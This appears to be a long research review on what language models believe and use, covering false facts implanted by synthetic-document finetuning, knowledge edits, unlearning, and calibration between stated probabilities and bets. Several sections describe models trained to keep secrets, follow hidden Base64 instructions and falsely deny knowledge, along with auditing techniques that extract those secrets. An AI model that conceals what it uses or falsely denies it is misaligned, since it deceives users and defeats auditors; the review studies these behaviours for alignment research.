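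When claims contradict each other, logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. For example, RippleEdits includes the rule that siblings have the same mother. If Prince and Nicholas are siblings but the model has a different mother stored for each, Prince could get Nicholas's mother, Nicholas could get Prince's mother, or the two could be half-brothers, in which case the rule would not apply. Read literally, Cohen and colleagues' rule would assign Nicholas's mother to Prince, but their illustration of relation specificity counts a change to Prince's mother as an error.

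The WALL-E question has a similar problem, because James Watt died in 1819. If he created WALL-E, either the film was made about two centuries earlier or Watt lived much later. If he lived later, the University of Glasgow may never have employed him.

In their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues in effect hold every other fact fixed and follow the chain from the new object, keeping only edits for which a complete new chain exists. This gives each question one definite answer, but the answer depends partly on a convention that the model may not know. An in-prompt edit can hint at the convention with the words "Imagine that", but a weight edit can't, because it presents the false fact as true.

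Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit, and use hand-written rules for 54 relations. They checked 200 of their test questions by hand and found that all of them made sense, unlike a question such as "The capital of Hillary Clinton is". The check did not cover whether the expected answers followed from the edits, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. Huang and colleagues did check the consequences their rules generated, for 200 RippleEdits edits, and judged 92.5% of the sets of neighbouring facts to be valid and free of conflicts.

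The best answer to the objection is to use real changes, because their consequences are matters of fact. When Rishi Sunak became prime minister, the prime minister's spouse changed too, and anyone can check who she is. Even with real changes, weight edits sometimes did worse than in-prompt edits. On the real recent facts in RippleEdits, LLaMA correctly answered 47.8% of the first kind of compositionality question after ROME, compared with 74.8% with the fact in the prompt. The objection also doesn't apply to consequences that hold under any reading of a false fact. For example, if Nicholas is Prince's sibling, Prince is Nicholas's sibling, whoever their mothers are.

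When an edit's consequences are unclear, some of the recorded failures may be reasonable answers. Cohen and colleagues counted "unknown" as a failure, and GPT-3, with the edit in its prompt, gave replies of this kind to 49% of a sample of logical generalisation questions. "Unknown" may be the best answer to the question of who Nicholas Carminowe's mother is, but it is a poor answer to the question of who his sibling is. A benchmark would have to score these two kinds of question separately to show how much of the problem lies with the model.

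## Facts implanted by training on documents

Editing a fact in a model's weights often changes what the model states without changing what it uses. Synthetic document finetuning is meant to change both, by training the model further on thousands of invented documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Rowan Wang and colleagues described the method on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. Researchers use it mainly for safety work, where they can test how a model behaves when it has a false belief about its own situation.

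Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe the claims implanted by this training. A model that deeply believes a claim should use it in related tasks and maintain it under scrutiny. Truth probes on the models' internal representations mostly classed the implanted claims as true, though stricter probes could still pick out all but the most plausible ones.

### From a claim to a training set

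One of their false claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). They implanted it in four steps:

1. Write an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which bakers use 450°F, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then propose specific documents of each type, write them, and finally criticise and revise them.
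3. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and mix the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Fine-tune the model to predict the next token throughout the mixture, as in pre-training, but without training it to produce the marker.

The account also defines what should follow from the claim, which is often unclear for knowledge edits. For example, if the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, the account can specify whether the length of the year changes.

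Models trained on the documents alone tend to bring up the claim in answers to only loosely related questions, so they could seem to use the claim when they are just mentioning it. Adding the marker and the web pages made this much less common, but the trained models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the account. The paraphrases changed the model's answers to direct questions about as well as varied documents did, but they were much worse at getting the model to use the implanted claim in other tasks. This fits the experiments on invented biographies, in which the wording of the training text largely determined whether a network could combine facts.

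The researchers added a notice to the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the least plausible claims, even though models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

### Four grades of false claim

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They graded the claims by how much each one conflicts with what the model had already learned.

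| Grade | Claims | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None, because the model has no data on the event |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event, but could easily have happened |
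| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

The researchers gave the original model a choice between the true and false versions of each claim and measured the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability was a good predictor of whether the training would work, and it explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

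The researchers compared document training with prompting and with the weight edit AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before the user's first message), each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. AlphaEdit can only replace one short object with another, so they had to break each account into single-sentence claims. Its poor results may therefore apply more to detailed stories than to simple facts, although making many more edits per claim didn't help.

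### Three tests of use

The downstream tasks were practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven or making a web page with a cake recipe. The questions about causal implications were about a consequence of the claim but did not mention the claim itself, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The third test used Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. One example is a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last, and that depends on how hot they run.

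Models given the claim in a prompt or through document training usually used it in all three tests, though both groups did worse on egregious claims in the practical tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use the claim.

Slocum and colleagues illustrate this with an invented psychological effect that supposedly makes traders place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. They asked three versions of the model whether a finance degree should include psychology courses. The document-trained and prompted models both recommended the courses and cited the invented research. The edited model discussed both sides and did not mention the effect.

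They also asked the models to estimate yearly tuition income from courses that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The document-trained model cited the effect and estimated $66 million, including some income from research partnerships. The prompted model cited it too, but its estimate of $23 million was almost the same as the edited model's $23.4 million. Each estimate is a single answer, so the differences could be due to chance. But the prompted model's answer shows that a model can mention a claim in its reasoning without the result depending on it. A stricter test would collect many estimates from each model and check whether the claim changes them.

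The results also depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet read descriptions of the true and false worlds and decided which one each answer fitted. The researchers excluded answers it judged ambiguous, and in the practical tasks they told it to treat generic answers as ambiguous. Suppose that, out of 100 oven programs, 40 bake cakes at the false temperature of 450°F, 10 bake them at 350°F and 50 let the user choose. The reported rate of using the false temperature would be 80%, although only 40% of the programs used it.

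For causal questions, the judge instead had to treat an answer that didn't mention the false claim as agreeing with the truth, so the rates for the two tests aren't directly comparable. The researchers also excluded refusals to answer open questions about events after the cutoff. The original model refused about 50% of the time and the document-trained model about 20%.

### Claims under challenge

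To test whether a model would keep a claim under pressure, Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about it in four settings. In the first, they asked the questions without adding any pressure. In the second, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the third, they gave the model a text that asserted the claim and asked what was wrong with it. In the fourth, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.

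Document-trained models kept most claims in all four settings but dropped some of the egregious ones. Prompted models often dropped their claims, especially after the warning about false training, and edited models also did poorly. On the Kansas vote, the warning led both the prompted and the edited model to say, correctly, that voters had rejected the amendment. The document-trained model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers asked it to criticise a text that made this claim, it commented on whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

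The document-trained model also defended the false result throughout the debate, but this is weaker evidence because its opponent's main argument was easy to answer. The opponent argued that such a narrow vote couldn't have changed the law immediately, even though a narrow majority is still a majority.

The trained model's belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned an account of what really happened. But the original model moved about as far towards most of the false claims when the search returned the false account. The fall may therefore show that models trust search results, rather than that the implanted beliefs were weak.

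Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It reversed its position while reasoning at most about 10% of the time. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that developers haven't trained models to question their own beliefs, so future models might do better.

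Raising the stakes helps distinguish belief from pretence. The researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then gave it situations where a false answer would cause harm. This model dropped subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more readily than the document-trained models. The result partly answers the objection that a chat model loses nothing by using a false fact, because a model trained to avoid harm has a reason to drop a claim it is only pretending to accept.

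### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

According to Newton, the gravitational force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, falls with the square of the distance r between them (G is a constant):

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

The implanted claim replaces r² with r³ in the law of gravitation. If the distance doubles, the true force falls to a quarter of its original value, but the false law predicts an eighth, so a physics problem about two planets can reveal which law a model uses without asking it to state the law.

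After document training, the model used the false inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that asserted the law, such as a student's homework, it correctly identified the law as false.

The original law was evidently still in the weights, since nothing in the implanted documents would have taught the model that the inverse cube law is wrong. Training on a few tens of thousands of documents had led the model to use the false law in calculations, but reading that law as someone else's claim seems to have made it recall the true one. The earlier experiments similarly showed that weight edits suppressed old facts without erasing them.

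The wording of the request probably helped. One version attributed the text to a different language model with false beliefs and asked exactly what was false. This directs the model toward the statement that fits least well with the rest of its knowledge. But the hint can't be the whole explanation, because the same request usually didn't help document-trained models find the error when the claim was more plausible.

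A fairer test would also ask the model to criticise a text that states the inverse square law. If it called that law false too, it would just be rejecting whatever law the text stated. If it accepted the true law and rejected the false one, it would be applying the true law when checking someone else's work but the false one in its own.

Other egregious claims showed a similar weakness. The researchers gave models full accounts of both the true and the false world and asked which was more likely to be true. For egregious claims, document-trained models chose the false account much less reliably than their answers to direct questions would suggest.

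Schwitzgebel's Ellen states a false rule about Spanish nouns but speaks correctly. The gravity model has the opposite inconsistency. It identifies a false law of gravity as false when it checks a text but uses that law in calculations, so anyone who uses the model to calculate an orbit is relying on the false law.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document training requires separate fine-tuning for every claim. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special slot in its system prompt. Sutradhar and Roger generated documents about many false facts and trained the model to follow each fact with a document that presupposed it. They also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat whatever was in the slot as false, and ordinary instructions, so that it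 would behave normally when the slot was empty or irrelevant.

They tested their main model, Qwen3-8B, on facts it had never seen, including that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked the model to plan a trip to Canada's capital for a travel guide, name the highest national capital in North America, and estimate the capital's height above sea level.

An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. In one experiment with 80 unseen facts, the original model followed the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers counted as belief. After training on 40 other facts, with 500 documents for each, the two figures rose to 57% and 32%. In a separate test with simple questions, the share of answers that counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after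 training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

This measure partly reflects whether a model cites its source. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" may fully believe it, and a model that never mentions the prompt may just have learned not to. Sutradhar and Roger made the second problem worse by adding training that rewarded answers for following the fact without mentioning the slot. They acknowledge that this training could have taught the model to hide its source without making it believe the fact.

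On causal questions and estimates, the model with the slot did nearly as well as models trained separately on documents about each fact, except for events after the cutoff. On practical tasks, it mentioned the prompt far more often than they did. The gap was clearer when questions challenged the implanted fact. Some did this by assuming the true fact, for example by asking which ferries give the best view of New York's skyline from the Atlantic coast. A model that consistently used the implanted claim that New York is in the Himalayas would contradict the question, and the separately trained models did so more often for every grade of claim.

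In another test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The researchers counted only the conversations in which the model asserted the fact at the start and maintained it after both objections. The separately trained models again did best, although the added reward training narrowed the difference.

Training on documents may make a model worse at recognising fiction in general. The model might then keep a false claim under challenge for that reason, which would make the implanted belief look stronger. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and various fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. The separately trained models had lost much of their ability to tell them apart, while the model with the slot kept most of it. However, these were small models, and the separate ones were trained without the web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed in,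 so the effect may be smaller in larger models trained with such pages.

### Beliefs learned from reactions

Documents can implant a claim by presupposing it, but a model can also acquire something like a belief from text that rarely mentions it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took their examples from cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that people's reactions come from core beliefs about themselves. They used three pairs of beliefs: worthless/worthy, unlovable/lovable and incapable/capable.

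For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who held that belief. No more than 1.2% of the reactions to any set of events contained a word that named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, with a separate version for each belief.

Their main test was a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers took the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. They concentrated on questions unlike the training examples, such as how the model would cope, what it would remember or why something had happened. Before training, a model chose the reply that matched a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, it chose the reply that matched its training 31% to 41%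 of the time, depending on the model.

The change went beyond a more negative or positive tone. When a model chose a reply with the right tone, it picked the exact belief from its training about half the time, compared with one-third if it chose among the three at random. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

The researchers also predicted which behaviour each belief would affect. Models trained on reactions from the "incapable" belief were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions than models trained on the "capable" one. They hadn't lost the facts, since both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option. On the questions that both got right, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often when it had the option.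 Training unrelated to a fact can therefore make a model less likely to state that fact when asked directly, even if the model knows it.

The models may not have acquired a belief in the full sense. The replies might simply have become more likely in any situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted how likely each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the belief it had learned. The predictions about behaviour were also only partly correct. The beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and several other measures changed with the overall tone rather than the particular belief.

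It is also unclear whether the belief was about the model itself. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the same reactions, presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, still produced about three-quarters of the shift, and each version judged other people in much the same way as it judged itself. Describing the belief in the prompt instead of training the model on it reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The training may therefore have taught the models to play a character and to infer how that character would behave in situations the training didn't cover.

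### Using a claim without endorsing it

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a prompted model used false claims in code, advice and estimates, so it believed them if a belief is whatever guides action. But it often gave them up when told to answer from first principles. The original model behaved similarly when the researchers told it to pretend. It answered open questions as if the claim were true, but did much worse when asked to examine its own reasoning. Testing whether a model uses a claim can't show whether it believes the claim or is pretending to, because in both cases it needs to work out what would follow if the claim were true.

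A model that keeps asserting an implanted fact when challenged doesn't necessarily believe it, since the model may resist correction in general. If it backs down, it may be giving the answer the question seems to want. It may also be responding reasonably, as a sensible person who learned that someone had tampered with their memory would become less sure of what they remembered, including things that were true. Researchers should therefore also give the model the same warnings and objections about true facts it learned in pre-training. If it abandoned those just as readily, the test would be measuring compliance rather than belief.

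The gravity model may hold two incompatible laws, with the kind of question determining which one it uses. It doesn't seem to be pretending, because nobody had told it to and it used the false inverse cube law by default. Researchers could test whether it holds both laws by asking it to solve a problem, giving the solution to a fresh copy of the model to check, and then asking that copy to solve a similar problem. If the copy rejected the inverse cube law and then used it, rejecting the law would have had no lasting effect on its calculations, even within one conversation.

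## Facts a model uses but does not state

The gravity model used a law that it called false when it checked someone else's work. A model can also use a fact that it does not state at all. In the oven example, one model writes a program that heats the oven to 100°C but replies "I don't know" when asked what temperature meringues bake at. Researchers have produced this mismatch by training models to keep a secret and by training them to forget a fact.

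### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three families of models to act on a fact while withholding it.

The secret-word models, made from Google's Gemma 2 9B, play a guessing game. Each learned from 300 conversations to give hints about one word, such as "gold", that never appears in the training text. Each gender model, also made from Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 answers that all suited a woman or all suited a man. One set recommended 18 mg of iron a day and the other 8 mg. No example stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. The hidden-instruction model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request together with an instruction, such as to reply in the style of a telegram, written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model learned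 to follow the instruction without revealing its contents.

The training also included examples of the models refusing to disclose their secrets, 150 for each of the smaller models and 5,000 for the larger one.

To check that the models used their secrets, the researchers gave each family a task that depended on its secret. They asked the secret-word models to think of any word and give a hint, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. They gave the hidden-instruction model 20 new coded instructions. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions, such as whether the user needs more than 15 mg of iron a day or around 8 mg. The original models scored at or near chance, while the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models with the secret in the prompt.

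The iron question closely resembles one of the training examples, so a model could get it right by repeating a learned answer, without inferring anything about the user. Correct answers to another question, about which sex chromosomes the user has, are harder to explain that way.

The researchers then asked for the secrets directly, sometimes with tricks such as asking which box to tick on a form. A smaller model, the auditor, was told what kind of secret to look for and guessed the secret from a single exchange. The table shows the best result for each kind of evidence. The hidden-instruction figures are similarity ratings out of 100 for the best of five guesses, and the others are percentages of correct guesses.

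| What the auditor had | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an ordinary request | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, with readings from inside the network | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Reply to a direct question | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, with readings from inside the network | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| The same, with a further reply to an unusual prompt | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

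The third row shows whether the models concealed the facts they used. With the gender models' replies to direct questions, the auditor did no better than chance, which is 50% for a guess between two genders. The secret-word models almost never revealed the word.

The unusual prompts had the model continue a conversation from a point where its usual refusal no longer came naturally. They almost always worked, except on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that English word, and the prompts worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

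Readings from inside the network identified the user's gender in 87% of cases on direct questions. On ordinary requests, similar readings from the original Gemma model didn't help the auditor, so the information must have come from the fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that a person could probably uncover these secrets through ordinary conversation. For example, someone could ask a model how much iron to take to find out which gender it was using.

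### Facts that survive unlearning

Machine unlearning is training meant to remove a fact from a model, for instance because the fact is private. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the old answer less probable. The obvious test is to ask the model for the fact afterwards, but a model that no longer states it might still use it elsewhere.

In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) removed single facts from models, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked multi-hop questions that depend on them, such as where Tesla's CEO was born. They measured how often a model ranked the right answer first. In one experiment, they penalised the old answers while also training on facts the model was supposed to keep. Phi-3.5 Mini's score then fell from 89.1% to 36.6% on the removed facts but rose from 81.4% to 88.5% on the multi-hop questions.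 Llama 3.1 8B forgot less, falling from 99.2% to 66.8% on the removed facts and from 98.1% to 90.0% on the multi-hop questions.

Shortcuts could explain part of this, because removing the CEO's name would leave any direct association between Tesla and Pretoria in place. The quality of Phi's written answers also declined on the multi-hop questions, but it declined almost as much on questions that didn't involve the removed facts.

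Newer results are less one-sided. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models, with direct questions and six kinds of multi-hop question. They measured:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

Models kept more of their accuracy on ordinary chains of facts than on direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and less in the other eight. Other kinds of question differed more from direct questions. After gradient ascent, Llama 3.1 8B lost 72.0% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 33.3% on questions answerable by ruling out alternatives. After a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, it lost 22.0% on direct questions and 81.3% on elimination questions. Some of the surviving answers may be guesses, because ruling out alternatives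 narrows the choice. Still, neither a direct question nor one type of indirect question is enough to establish that a model has lost a fact.

### Working out a fact that the model won't state

A fact can also be recoverable without surviving in any form, if the model keeps other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example from an invented family. Suppose that a developer has removed the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, and someone asks the model three questions:

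1. Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores? The model replies that it doesn't know.
2. Who is Xavier Ross to Wyatt Ross? "Father."
3. Who is Xavier Ross to Camila Flores? "Husband."

The last two answers imply the first, by the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. In a real family the conclusion would only be probable, because Xavier might have had Wyatt with someone else. Removing either supporting fact would prevent this inference, but the model might still infer the answer from other facts it has learned, such as that Wyatt has a sister whose mother is Camila.

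Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if nothing the model still knows implies it. They taught four small models 700 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove one family relationship at a time, for 55 relationships. For each, they worked out the minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every route, and used the set that the method came closest to removing:

recall = facts in the set that the method removed ÷ all facts in the set

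Gradient ascent could remove a single fact without much damage, but blocking every route to it could require removing more than ten facts. When methods deeply removed one relationship, reaching a recall of 0.8, even the best kept only 77% of the other facts the model had learned about these people.

With real facts, the connections are looser. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge how strongly a model's remaining facts supported a fact that someone had tried to remove. The measured effectiveness of removal fell by at least 20% in most cases compared with testing the fact alone. In one case, a model had become too uncertain to count as knowing that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the architects to a property company, and that company to the building, and the judge inferred the removed fact from these links.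 But an architect's link to a building's owner is weak evidence about who designed the building, so the judge may have counted an informed guess as knowledge.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the test on larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still contain the fact that they have the same parents. Wang and Niu's team treated such facts as links between Ron and Ginny, and searched for the easiest set of links to cut that would leave no route between them. Their score is 0 if the routes are as strong as before and 1 if all are broken. With negative preference optimisation, a common method, the score on Qwen rose from 0.79 to 0.93 when the researchers removed the selected links as well as the target fact. However, the share of nearby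 facts on which Qwen's answer stayed the same fell from 89% to 78%.

In Qwen, removing only the target gave a score of 0.79, which means that the removal had already broken most of the routes and so damaged knowledge it wasn't aimed at. In Gemma, the score was 0.57. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, argue on other evidence that unlearning changes the structure of a model's knowledge as well as its output. Before unlearning, the models in their study recalled facts closely tied to the rest of their knowledge more often than other facts, and afterwards they recalled them less often.

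In the tests by Wu, Wei and Wang and their colleagues, a rule, a judge or a calculation connected the facts, so the unlearned model didn't have to connect them itself. These tests can show that someone could recover a fact by questioning the model, but not that the model still uses it.

### Three explanations for a denial

A model that uses a fact but denies having it may be concealing the fact, or it may be unable to report what drives its behaviour. The direct question may also trigger a refusal that the model learned in training.

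People often use facts they can't report. In an example from Schwitzgebel, Ellen does this when she speaks Spanish. A model is in a similar position if it copies 100°C from a memorised oven program, or if it stores a fact in only one direction.

A learned refusal works differently, because the model may be able to report the fact easily but doesn't use it in the reply. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 Mini to answer "I don't know" about facts they wanted to remove. The model also began to give this answer about facts it was supposed to keep. For those facts, the overlap between its written answers and the correct ones fell from 81.2% to 28.9%, yet it still ranked the right answer first for 81.1% of them, compared with 87.7% before. A model that gives a cautious date for its knowledge cutoff may likewise be repeating a learned answer.

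The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Concealing the fact | Unable to report it | Learned refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a similar question where there is nothing to hide | Answers normally | Answers normally | Refuses again |
| Ask in a form that the training didn't cover | Withholds the fact if the purpose of the question is clear | Doesn't state the fact | States the fact |
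| Set a task that would give the fact away | Avoids relying on the fact | Relies on the fact | Relies on the fact |
| Ask whether the denial was true | May admit that it was false | Can't tell | Can recognise that it was false |

These are tendencies, and a model that conceals a fact carelessly could look just like one that has learned to refuse. Concealment is also hard to rule out, because a model that hides a fact well will keep hiding it when questioned further.

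The gender models mostly fit the last column, even though their training was meant to make them conceal. They named the user's gender when an unusual prompt got past the refusal, which is evidence that they were able to state it. They also revealed it whenever someone asked about iron, which a model trying to conceal the gender would have had reason to avoid. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, especially in the word game. That would explain why information from the network's internal states hardly helped the auditor in that game. The gender models' internal states did reflect the gender during direct questions, but to show that this information contributed to the denial, researchers would have to change it inside the model and see whether the denial changed.

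The same approach can show whether unlearning removed information or only suppressed it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a different paper from the one by Wei and colleagues, describes training a decoder for each layer of an unlearned model and testing whether it can generate the removed material from that layer's internal state. If it can, the information is still in the network, although the model may not be able to use it.

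*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) studies Chinese models that weren't built for an experiment and that give false or misleading answers on censored subjects. When asked to classify its own answers as true or false, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored model, which the paper treats as the upper limit. This is good evidence that the false answers weren't due to inability, because the model could recognise them as false. But it doesn't show whether the model was using the truth when it gave the false answer or only when it checked the answer later.

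A model that leaves a fact unstated is dishonest only if it is concealing the fact, since to lie in the MASK benchmark's sense, the model must contradict its own belief and intend to be believed. A model that can't report a fact may say something false about itself, but it isn't contradicting anything it could have reported. A model with a learned refusal may falsely say "I don't know", but if the fact played no part in the reply, the model didn't choose the reply to hide it.

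Withholding a fact isn't always dishonest. When a secret-word model replies that it can't reveal the word, it admits to having a secret. When a gender model replies "I have no information about your gender", it makes a false claim, which would be a lie if the model made it to keep the user from finding out. The original Gemma model could truthfully give the same reply, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the reply is dishonest.

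## Stated probabilities and the decisions a model makes

On many questions, a model can reasonably state only a probability. Its decisions should then depend on that probability in ways anyone can calculate.

Suppose a model says that it is 60% likely to rain on Saturday. In a fresh conversation, someone offers it a bet that gains 2 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't. If p is the probability of rain, accepting gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero whenever p is above one-third. At 60%, the average gain is 0.8 points. A model that declines has acted as if rain were at most 33% likely, which contradicts the figure it stated. For any bet that gains r points or loses 1, accepting pays if

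p > 1 ÷ (r + 1)

| Points gained if it rains | Points lost if it doesn't | Accepting pays if rain is more likely than | Average return at 60% | Choice that contradicts "60%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5% | +11.0 | Declining |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | +2.0 | Declining |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% | +0.8 | Declining |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.2 | Declining |
| 0.5 | 1 | 66.7% | −0.1 | Accepting |

A refusal contradicts the stated figure only if the model's goal is to score as many points as possible on average. A cautious person might decline a bet that pays on average, because losing would hurt them more than winning would help. But declining the 2-to-1 bet at 60% would take extreme caution. Under logarithmic utility, a standard formula in which each extra pound matters less the more one already has, a person would decline it only if the stake were about three-quarters or more of everything they had. A contradiction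 also requires the model to assign the same probability in both conversations, and a model that reasons afresh each time may reach 60% in one and 30% in the other.

### Bets against a model's own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers asked each model for a forecast. They also told it the market's probability, 45.4% for this question, and had it bet part of $100 on yes or no.

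No model bet in line with its forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts more than half the time. Most of the models could do the task itself, since all but Gemma 2 9B bet on the right side when the market gave a fair coin a 25% or 75% chance of landing heads. Each model also mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the betting goal from average winnings to logarithmic utility.

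Learning the market's probability can't by itself explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that forecasts 70% and learns that the market's probability is 45% might reasonably lower its forecast to 60%, but it should still bet on "yes". However, the betting prompt also required the model to form its own estimate first, and a new estimate can differ from the old one. If the model's original forecast was 47%, a slightly lower estimate would fall below the market's 45% and switch the bet to "no". Changed estimates can't be the whole explanation, because models also bet against forecasts they had made with high confidence.

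The method used to obtain the forecasts probably matters too. In one method, the model had to answer "T" or "F" immediately, and the researchers used the probability of "T" as its confidence. That number measures the model's tendency to answer "T", which may have little to do with its estimate of how likely the event is. Across the study's tests, confidence measured this way differed from actual accuracy by about 43 percentage points on average, compared with 13 points when the model stated a number.

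Pal and colleagues found similar mismatches outside betting. They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that would always return the right answer, and told them to use it only if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but Mistral Small's decisions to search had almost no relationship to its stated confidence. In another test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would change its less confident answers more readily and score 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

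Models whose confidence was more accurate were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17, but it was calculated from only seven models. Pal and colleagues think their methods may not capture the confidence a model acts on, and that a model may not have a fixed confidence.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that each of a model's answers is an imperfect reading of one hidden number, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief. They test whether that number can predict the model's other answers. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of cases from their chain-of-thought experiment (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments), with 500 cases of each kind.

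A medical case lists a patient's details, such as age, blood pressure history and smoking. A Werewolf case is the transcript of a game from one player's point of view. A scientific case contains the materials from a survey experiment, and the model forecasts which of two groups gave higher answers. One experiment tested whether people who had read about rising share prices, rather than about mobile networks, thought blue-collar workers were doing better.

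Each case came with 16 prompts. The table gives the versions for kidney disease.

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice among five options | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen the patient |
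| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Screen or not, if missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise |

The last three examples describe the same decision in different words, because each makes "yes" the better choice when the probability is above 20%. The other versions used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

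Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z. It lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no prompt j, they assume:

logit P(yes to prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

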